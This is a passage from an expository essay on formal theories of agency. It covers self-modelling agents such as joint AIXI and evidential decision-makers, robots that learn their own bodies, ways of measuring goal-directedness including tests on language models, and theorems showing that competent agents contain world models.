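2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
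3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this about itself.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of S would make S true can also prove S.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

Searching for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. The agent goes wrong by using true statements about an action it won't take as a guide to what that action would achieve. A reinforcement learner that treats its action as an input from outside would compare 5 with 10. Demski and Garrabrant's example therefore shows that an agent that models itself also needs a sound way to consider actions it may never take, not that an agent needs to model itself.

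Still, an agent that is part of its environment can make bad predictions if it assumes that nothing can change it and that nothing else runs on the same program. Hutter's AIXI assumes both. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and since no computer can run AIXI, none of those environments contains it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct remedy. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its actions and observations as one sequence generated by a single program. They test it in an environment where each observation repeats the last action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because its hypothesis that observations copy actions is never wrong and so never loses weight. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the actions. Wyeth and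 Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole run of correct copies shrinks towards zero.

The failure occurs because the model leaves some probability unassigned at each step, to allow for a program that stops producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, even if an opponent chooses its actions. It is still unknown whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

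Wyeth and Hutter's negative result also assumes the worst possible actions, which no computer program could produce. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce them. Wyeth and Hutter think an earlier proposal solves the problem neatly. It gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Such agents can be among their own hypotheses, but they still need unlimited computing power.

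### When one's own choice really is evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents designed to treat their own actions as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warn against. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including both the agent's policy and its environment. The agent therefore has a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action given its history, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next observation given its history and action. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs about the universe using both its action and the observation.

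In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose the agent treats its choice as an intervention and believes that the copy will cooperate with some probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 2*p* on average, while defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is better by 1 whatever *p* is. But if the agent treats its choice as evidence about what an identical program will do, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The same reasoning can favor cooperating with an inexact copy. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m*, cooperating earns 2*m* and defecting earns *m* + 3(1 − *m*), so cooperating is better when *m* is above 0.75.

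Both examples involve a common cause. In the box problem, knowledge of the prize's position caused the expert's choice, but the imitator chose without that knowledge, so its choice isn't evidence of where the prize is. In the twin problem, the shared program causes both players' choices, so an agent's choice is good evidence about its copy's. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on this and still disagree about how to act. Causal decision theorists recommend defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't influence the copy. Evidential decision theorists recommend cooperating, because learning that the agent had cooperated would be the best news.

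Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential approach. It allows new forms of cooperation, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily handle interventions. The second reason is one of convenience and doesn't show that a rational agent should reason this way.

Their approach also moves the problem of self-delusion into the agent's model of itself. If such an agent considers only universes in which whoever opens a box knows where the prize is, it will make the same mistake as the naive imitator. If it is certain that it chooses without that knowledge, its choice is no evidence about the boxes, and conditioning gives 1/2. So the agent can do without a separate mark on its actions only if it accurately models how it chooses them. The guarantees of Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe,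 with the agent in it.

They also prove that the richer self-model makes no difference if an agent initially regards its own policy and its environment as independent. Such an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that treats itself as separate from its world, because learning about itself tells it nothing about anything else. The richer model matters when the two are connected, for example because another agent in the environment runs similar code, and it can then improve predictions too. Suppose that the agent's program and its environment each take 100 bits to describe, but only 110 bits together because they share so much. The guaranteed upper limit on total prediction error would be about 110 bits for an agent that models them together and 200 for one that models them separately, though the actual errors may be closer together.

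A more ordinary use for a model of one's own policy is planning with limited computing power. An agent may look only one step ahead and use this self-model to estimate how well it will do after that. If it has been improving, the self-model can predict that it will go on improving. An agent with unlimited computing power can work out the best action at every future step, so in Meulemans and colleagues' framework it ignores its self-model when it chooses.

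An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, already worked this way. It learns separate models of its policy and its environment, so it can predict its own actions but does not model itself as part of the world. Self-prediction can therefore replace some planning without the strongest form of self-model.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

These agents are mathematical ideals, but engineers have also built robots that model their own bodies. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure by comparing its motor commands with the sensor readings that followed. It used the resulting model to find a way to walk. When the researchers removed part of one leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), on learning the geometry of a robot's joints, cites this work.

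More recent robots learn from images. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used two robot arms with four joints each and one ordinary camera. An arm moved through many positions while the camera took a small picture of each, producing 12,000 examples. The researchers used 10,000 to develop the model and the other 2,000 to test it.

The model takes the joint angles and a point in space, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point. A program can run the model on many points to draw the silhouette that should appear in the camera image. Training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the real image, so nobody has to supply the arm's dimensions or equations for its movement. The model takes up 333 kilobytes.

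With this model, an arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles to reach a target. For the second task, the researchers supplied the positions and sizes of the obstacles. A planning program then used the model to predict which points the arm would fill at each combination of joint angles, and rejected any combination in which the arm would overlap an obstacle.

To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one. The predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's pictures, which showed that something was wrong. They then trained the model further on between 10 and 10,000 pictures of the bent arm, after which its predictions fit the new shape.

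The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful model of its body from modest data, but not that it has to learn one. Engineers normally write such models by hand, and the main comparisons measured how well different methods predicted pictures, not how well an arm performed without any self-model. A robot like Herbert can do some jobs, such as collecting drink cans, without planning a path through space. But an arm that has to plan its way around obstacles before it moves needs some information about where its parts will be.

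The arm's model contains part of the strongest kind of self-model, because it represents the robot as an object that can hit things and change shape. It lacks the middle kind, because it predicts where the arm will be at given joint angles but not which angles the planning program will choose. The model also covers only the robot's own body. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) concerns robots that distinguish themselves from others by matching what they sense of their own posture with what they see. A robot can do this without modeling how it chooses its movements.

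## Measuring whether a system has goals, 2017 to 2026

The researchers who built these robots chose the robots' targets, but someone who meets an unfamiliar system has to work out from the outside whether it has a goal at all. Since 2017, several groups have tried to make this judgement by calculation or experiment. They study goal-directedness, which is how well an outcome that a system tends to bring about explains its behaviour as circumstances change.

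A mouse in a row of three squares can illustrate their approaches. The mouse starts in the middle, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on and moves one square.

### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A device follows rules that link what it senses to what it does. An agent does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer who initially considers both equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

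P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)]

For the mouse, the device hypothesis has two unknown numbers, the probability of going left when the smell comes from the left and when it comes from the right. The agent hypothesis has only one, the probability of moving towards the cheese. If every value of these numbers is equally likely at first, the formulas of Orseau and his co-authors give these results for ten trials, five with the cheese on each side:

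| What the mouse does | Probability if it is a device | Probability if it is an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1/36 | 1/11 | 0.77 |
| Goes to the cheese four times out of five on each side | 1/900 | 1/495 | 0.65 |
| Always goes left | 1/36 | 1/2,772 | 0.01 |

The agent hypothesis does better in the first row because it has one fewer unknown number. But the conclusion depends on which goals the observer considers. If "reach the left square" is as likely a goal as "get the cheese", the probability that the third mouse is an agent rises from 0.01 to 0.62. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability as subjective, reflecting the observer's background knowledge.

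In the paper's tests, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its path straight to the magenta balloon was over 900 times more likely under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. It counted as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall.

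### Changing what the mouse's actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method in *Discovering Agents*. First, it provides little evidence when there are few possible behaviours. After one trial, for instance, both hypotheses give the cheese-seeking mouse's move a probability of 1/2. Second, it considers only what a system actually does, so it cannot distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from an agent trying to stop the water.

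Kenton and colleagues instead call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. Their own mouse walks on ice and has to choose a direction without smelling the cheese. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. An experimenter can change either number:

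| Mouse lands where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

These are interventions on mechanisms, the rules by which one thing depends on another. Moving the cheese once would reveal nothing, because the mouse couldn't know about it. The experimenter has to keep the change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn. The experiment then has three parts:

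1. Change how often the mouse slips, or which side the cheese is usually on. The mouse changes direction, so its choice depends on both.
2. Hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and change the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
3. Undo that change, but now carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Then change which side the cheese is usually on. The mouse no longer adapts, so it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

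From these results, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm identifies the mouse's direction as a decision and the cheese as its goal. They prove the algorithm correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always make the best choice available.

The rock fails the first part because if someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size and water flows past it. A thermostat also fails, because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool it. Engineers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues usually count the training of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but not the resulting fixed policy. A fixed policy could still pass if training had taught it to work out from its first few slips how the ice behaves. In *Interpreting systems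 as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can interpret a machine's states as beliefs, regardless of the machine's origins.

To pass, the mouse must learn how its choices affect where it ends up, so it has to keep some trace of what it chose. It doesn't have to predict its own choices or represent itself as something the ice could injure.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

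The experiment with the ice gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, want a matter of degree, and measure how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that it serves a given goal. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, it is:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

Here *s* is what the mouse smells, *d* is its move and *n* is the number of moves available. The average, E, is over what the mouse actually does. The prediction π_β comes from the utility U, a number for how good each result is:

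π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s))

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is zero, the formula predicts random moves, and as β grows, it gives the best move a higher probability. The formula's policy is the most random of all policies that achieve the goal equally well, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 0.5 yields log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that always goes left scores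 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. For readers who object to this, MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a score a minus sign.

A system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence. A weather-forecasting program therefore scores zero for goal-directedness towards storms, however accurate it is. It can still score well for the goal of making its forecasts match the weather.

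The measure gives success a higher score when it is hard to achieve by luck. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a windy grid where the agent had to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8. When their algorithm could search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better.

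MEG cannot always distinguish means from ends. If the mouse can affect its meal only by opening a certain door, it will score at least as high for opening the door as for eating. The second part of the experiment with the ice could separate the two. The score also applies only to the circumstances the observer has sampled. A mouse that heads for anything yellow will score 0.69 for cheese as long as the grid contains nothing else yellow.

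MacDermott and colleagues criticise the earlier approach because its result can depend on whether the modeller labels something a mechanism, even when the causal relations are the same. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few things.

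### Two creatures with the same score

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that behaviour can't settle whether a system has goals of its own. Her evidence comes from simulated creatures that, like Beer's agent, had to catch some falling objects and avoid others. Blocks one unit wide were food and blocks three units wide were dangerous. Each creature had at most two sensors, two motors and four other elements, each either on or off. She and her colleagues ran 50 separate evolutions of 60,000 generations each, and 13 produced creatures that never made a mistake.

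Albantakis compares two of these perfect creatures. In one, signals run only one way, from the sensors through the other elements to the motors. In the other, two of the inner elements also affect each other. She describes the difference using integrated information, written Φ (phi). Cutting a network into parts destroys information about how those parts constrain one another, and Φ is roughly the amount destroyed by the least damaging cut. It is zero in the one-way network, where at least one part is unaffected by the rest, and above zero for the two elements that form a loop.

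Albantakis thinks the loop makes those two elements a single thing with its own boundary, while any boundary around the one-way network is the observer's choice. She thinks only a system with its own boundary could have goals that mean something to the system itself. The looped creature is still far too simple to have such goals. We say that it "tries" to catch small blocks because we know the rule the experimenters used to select it.

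Two mice could always reach the cheese and adapt to the ice in the same way, even if one had one-way wiring and the other had loops. The approaches based on behaviour must give both mice the same result. More trials wouldn't distinguish them, because a one-way network with enough elements could in principle do any task that a looped one can. In practice, looped networks need fewer elements. Only six of the 13 perfect strains had loops, but when the creatures had to tell apart blocks of four sizes, they evolved more integrated networks.

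The two creatures show that different structures can produce the same performance. Whether this difference matters for having goals depends on whether integrated information theory is correct. That theory of consciousness ties what a system is for itself to its causal structure. Someone who attributes goals in order to predict behaviour can ignore Φ here, since both creatures will catch the next small block.

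### Whether agency depends on how one looks

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making certain choices, which together they call a reference frame. They divide the enactivists' definition of agency into four conditions, each of which requires a choice:

- An agent has a boundary. But a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
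- It is the source of its actions. This depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues concede that if their model of the mouse left out the cheese, the algorithm would conclude that the mouse cares about its position for its own sake.
- It has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of 20 degrees, and if the reward is always zero, all behaviour is optimal.
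- It adapts to what it senses. A mouse that follows its nose changes direction with the cheese, but it also follows the same fixed rule every time.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to them. A train passenger is moving relative to the platform and still relative to the seat, but whoever describes the motion can't choose the speed in either frame. Similarly, the mice's MEG scores depend on which goal is being measured, but preferring one goal doesn't change the scores for either. With cheese as the goal, the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0.69 and the one that always goes left scores 0, and these scores are reversed when the goal is the left square.

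Some frames are better than others. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, but it predicts behaviour no better than chance, so its MEG is always zero. The verdict on the thermostat changes for a different reason. An observer who includes the engineers is asking about a larger system.

Some of the arbitrariness remains, because no fact determines how large a change in behaviour counts as adapting, or what score makes something an agent. This is a problem for a yes-or-no test, but much less so for a graded measure. Choosing what to measure is a harder problem, since an observer who never considers cheese as a possible goal will find no goal in the mouse. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but mention predictive power as a candidate. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof as yet. Albantakis would reject at least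 their first point, because in her theory the system's own causal structure fixes its boundary.

### Goals and intentions

Goal-directedness is a pattern across many situations, whereas a formal account of intention, such as the one Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018, concerns which effects of an action were reasons for taking it. Suppose the mouse wakes the cat whenever it takes the cheese. The goal of waking the cat then predicts the mouse's moves as well as the goal of getting the cheese does.

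One can tell an intended effect from a side effect by asking whether the agent would act the same way if the effect were going to happen anyway. For example, a mouse goes to one side, gets some cheese and wakes a cat. If the mouse were sure to get the cheese whichever way it went, it would have no reason to choose that side, so it intended to get the cheese. If the cat were going to wake up anyway, the mouse would still go for the cheese, so waking the cat was a side effect.

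### Tests on language models

Low scores can come from weak ability as well as weak pursuit of a goal. One mouse may always follow its nose, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time. Another may have a perfect nose but wander off on one trial in five. If *s* in the MEG formula stands for where the cheese is, rather than what the mouse smells, both mice score 0.19.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from pursuit by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

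GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

If getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as −1, both mice average 0.6 and a mouse that moves at random averages 0. The mouse with the poor nose couldn't have done better, so its GD is 0.6/0.6, or 1. The wanderer could have averaged 1, so its GD is 0.6/1, or 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. There were four tasks:

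- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: also build those towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and the world's replies sometimes include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
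- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

The researchers measured a model's capabilities by testing each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's 17 and the model's 16. The model's goal-directedness (GD) is then 0.5, because it improved on random towers by half as much as the simulated builder did.

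The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the first and last tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Models often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, which suggests that it reflects something about the model and not just the task.

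These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The measure also assumes that an ability shown in isolation is still available during a longer task. And because the researchers supplied each goal, the tests measure how well a model pursues a given goal, not whether it has goals of its own.

A successor study replaced the mouse with a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, presented as text. The model chose the best moves less often when the grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

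In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. This resembles the experiments on the icy floor, and suggests that the model treated the key mostly as a means to an end. But the key still influenced where the model went, since 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This may be partly because the prompt explained what keys were for.

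Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders on the model's internal activity. The decoders recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. The model's actions broadly fitted the decoded map. But a decoder can find information that the system itself never uses, as Albantakis warned about similar methods in brain research. A stronger test would be to change the goal's position in the model's internal activity and see whether the model moves to the new position.

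## Theorems that competent agents have world models, 2024 to 2026

Arghal and colleagues trained decoders to find a map inside one language model. Since 2024, several researchers have published mathematical proofs that cover every system that performs well enough, whatever its internal structure. Most of these proofs assume that an agent does well in many different situations, then show that an observer could work out its environment from its choices alone.

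### A harbour master who adapts to every change

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a decision-maker must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They describe the environment as variables connected by causal arrows. The decision-maker sees some of the variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. The decision-maker's regret, δ, is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

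The changes are interventions, which may fix a variable at some value, shift it by a set amount or hide it from the decision-maker. A mixed intervention picks one of several changes at random, with known probabilities. The decision-maker is told which change has happened but can't practise under the new conditions. Being told makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here, it would also need to know if it weren't told.

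The theorem's two main conditions are that the best policy depends on what the environment is like and that the decision does not affect the environment. Under these conditions, if the regret stays within δ for every change of this kind, the decision-maker's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For small δ, the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero for a perfect decision-maker.

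The barometer and the storm can illustrate the proof. A harbour master either closes the port or leaves it open. He scores 1 if he closes it on a day with a storm or leaves it open on a day without one, and 0 otherwise. He always makes the best choice, and on these mornings he can't see the barometer. An observer knows the scoring rule and wants to find out whether moving the needle affects the weather:

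1. The observer tells him that someone will push the needle down. A storm still has a probability of 0.26, so he leaves the port open.
2. The observer tells him that someone will force a storm to happen. He closes the port.
3. The observer now describes a mixture. With probability *q* someone will push the needle down, and otherwise someone will force a storm. Leaving the port open scores 0.74*q* on average, and closing it scores 0.26*q* + (1 − *q*).
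4. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, he switches from closing the port to leaving it open. The two scores are equal when *q* is 1/1.48, or about 0.68.
5. If *p* is the probability of a storm after someone pushes the needle down, the switch comes at *q* = 1/(2 − 2*p*). The observer solves this and gets *p* = 0.26.

Pushing the needle up gives the same switching point, so the needle doesn't affect storms. The full proof repeats the procedure with every variable except one held fixed. With the needle held still, changing the pressure from normal to low raises the probability of a storm from 0.1 to 0.9, which reveals the arrow from pressure to storm. A harbour master who confused seeing a low reading with making one would expect a storm with probability 0.65 whenever someone pushed the needle down, and would close the port with a regret of 0.48.

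The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments because there are finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might change the spread of the scores without changing their average, and then none of the agent's choices would reveal it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

Their theorem has very strong requirements. The decision-maker has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including forced storms. They expect that a decision-maker that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. The theorem also requires that decisions have no effect on the environment, which suits weather forecasting and image classification but excludes chess and driving. They think the proof would extend to such cases, but they don't extend it. As it stands, the theorem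 is about adapting to change, not about an agent acting in a loop with its environment.

### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn to agents whose actions do change their environment. These agents face new goals instead of new environments. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities stay the same over time;
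- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state;
- the agent's policy picks one definite action for each history and goal.

A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, *n*, is the number of goals in it. A goal can also join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

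The failure rate, again written δ, is measured relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a). For any depth above 1, the estimate P̂ satisfies:

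|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.14 at depth 21, 0.046 at depth 201 and 0.014 at depth 2,001. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 2,001, the error is also at most 0.046. So an agent that succeeds even modestly at very long tasks must have a policy that contains accurate information about the environment.

The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 21 is 0.01, ten times the probability, so the agent's world model could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

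### Reading a probability from a robot's bets

Suppose that the can-collecting robot's battery drops from high to low in 30 per cent of searches, and that an observer doesn't know this figure. The observer can give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Wait first. Then search ten times with a high battery, recharging as necessary, and have the battery drop at most *k* times.
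- Recharge first. Then do the same, but have the battery drop more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the battery drops, so its first action is in effect a bet. The observer asks about each value of *k* in turn:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* drops | Chance of more than *k* drops | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Recharge |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Recharge |
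| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Recharge |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wait |

An optimal robot switches at *k* = 3. The probability of a drop is therefore between about 0.26 and 0.36, because the robot would have switched earlier if it were lower and later if it were higher. Each of the ten trials has two sub-goals, searching and getting the right result. Counting the first action, the goal therefore has a depth of 21.

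The observer learns less from an imperfect robot. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot may bet either way at *k* = 2, because 0.38 is just over 60 per cent of 0.62. If it switches at 3, the observer can conclude only that the probability is between about 0.22 and 0.40. More trials would narrow the range again.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The observer needs only the robot's first action in each case and never has to look at its program. But the method can miss knowledge that doesn't affect a system's choices, for instance if the system has a good model but plans badly. Decoders might find such knowledge.

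### The experiment with 20 states

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

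For goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The researchers also measured the greatest goal depth, *n*, at which an agent's average failure rate was no more than 4 per cent. The error was roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep would have about half the error.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked because their average performance was good. But each agent had been built to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from such an agent's choices, but offers no evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

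### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound gives no useful information about goals of depth 1. To find out whether this is only a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied agents whose goals concern only the next state. They proved that even a perfect agent of this kind needs no world model.

Suppose a bell rings with probability 0.9 if the agent pulls the left lever and 0.5 if it pulls the right one. An agent that wants the bell to ring at the next step pulls the left lever. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. If both levers worked equally well, either choice would be optimal, whatever the probability. Someone who saw only the agent's choices therefore could not rule out any value from 0 to 1 for either lever.

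In the battery example, the robot's first action only showed which way it was betting. An agent with an immediate goal can't place a bet like this, because its first action also determines the result. It has to know which lever is better, but not how good either one is. So acting well requires a world model only if the agent can handle many goals that take several steps.

This is compatible with Brooks's can-collecting robot, which had one job and mostly responded to what was in front of it. Richens and colleagues reject the broader hope that researchers could build a general agent without facing the difficulty of learning how the world works. If their assumptions hold, training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

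They also concede that their theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. In the battery example, the entries would read "recharge, recharge, recharge, wait, wait", and an observer could work out the probability from where they change. That counts as a world model if the term means information from which the next state can be predicted, but the observer has to calculate the prediction because the table cannot.

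### Why new environments demand more than new goals

The transition function gives the results of the agent's own actions. It need not explain how two things that change at the same time affect each other. Suppose that an agent's state includes the next day's air pressure and barometer reading, and that nothing it does affects either. Its transition function gives these probabilities:

| | Low reading | Higher reading |
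|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Normal pressure | 0.08 | 0.72 |

These four numbers are equally consistent with the pressure moving the needle and with the needle changing the pressure. An agent can use them to plan for any goal about pressure and readings without knowing which one causes the other.

Now someone fixes the needle at "low". The probability of low pressure stays at 0.20 in the first world but rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, in the second. To choose well after this change, an agent needs to know whether the pressure affects the needle or the needle affects the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their comparison relies partly on the 2024 theorem, whose proof covers only decisions that have no effect on the environment.

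The difference would disappear in this case if the agent could move the needle itself. The transition function would then have to give the probability of low pressure after that action. The function contains causal information, but only about interventions the agent can make.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the whole state.

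Random choices make the bets harder to interpret. A robot that tosses a coin to decide its first action, and then carries out the searches, wins half of its bets on average, whatever the true probability is. No robot can win more than all of them, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best. It therefore achieves a failure rate of 0.5 on these bets while knowing nothing about the battery. Cifuentes requires a rate below 0.5 and looks at which first action the robot prefers at each value of *k*. With *N* trials, which correspond to a depth of 2*N* + 1, the error is at most:

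√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For a probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.2 and 1,000 trials, this limit is 0.022. The original theorem gives 0.016 for an agent that doesn't choose at random. Randomness therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the agent still needs a model.

The result for hidden states applies even to a robot that can't see anything. If the robot places its bet and then acts at random, it will eventually make ten searches with a high battery, and the number of drops will follow the same probabilities as before. Acting at random is therefore as good as any other method, and only the bet requires knowledge. To bet well, the robot has to know the probability of a drop, even though it can never observe one.

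Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that it depends on the goals referring to the real states rather than to what the robot observes, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to its observations, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. The result also depends on the robot having unlimited time, and a penalty for slowness could make the theorem false.

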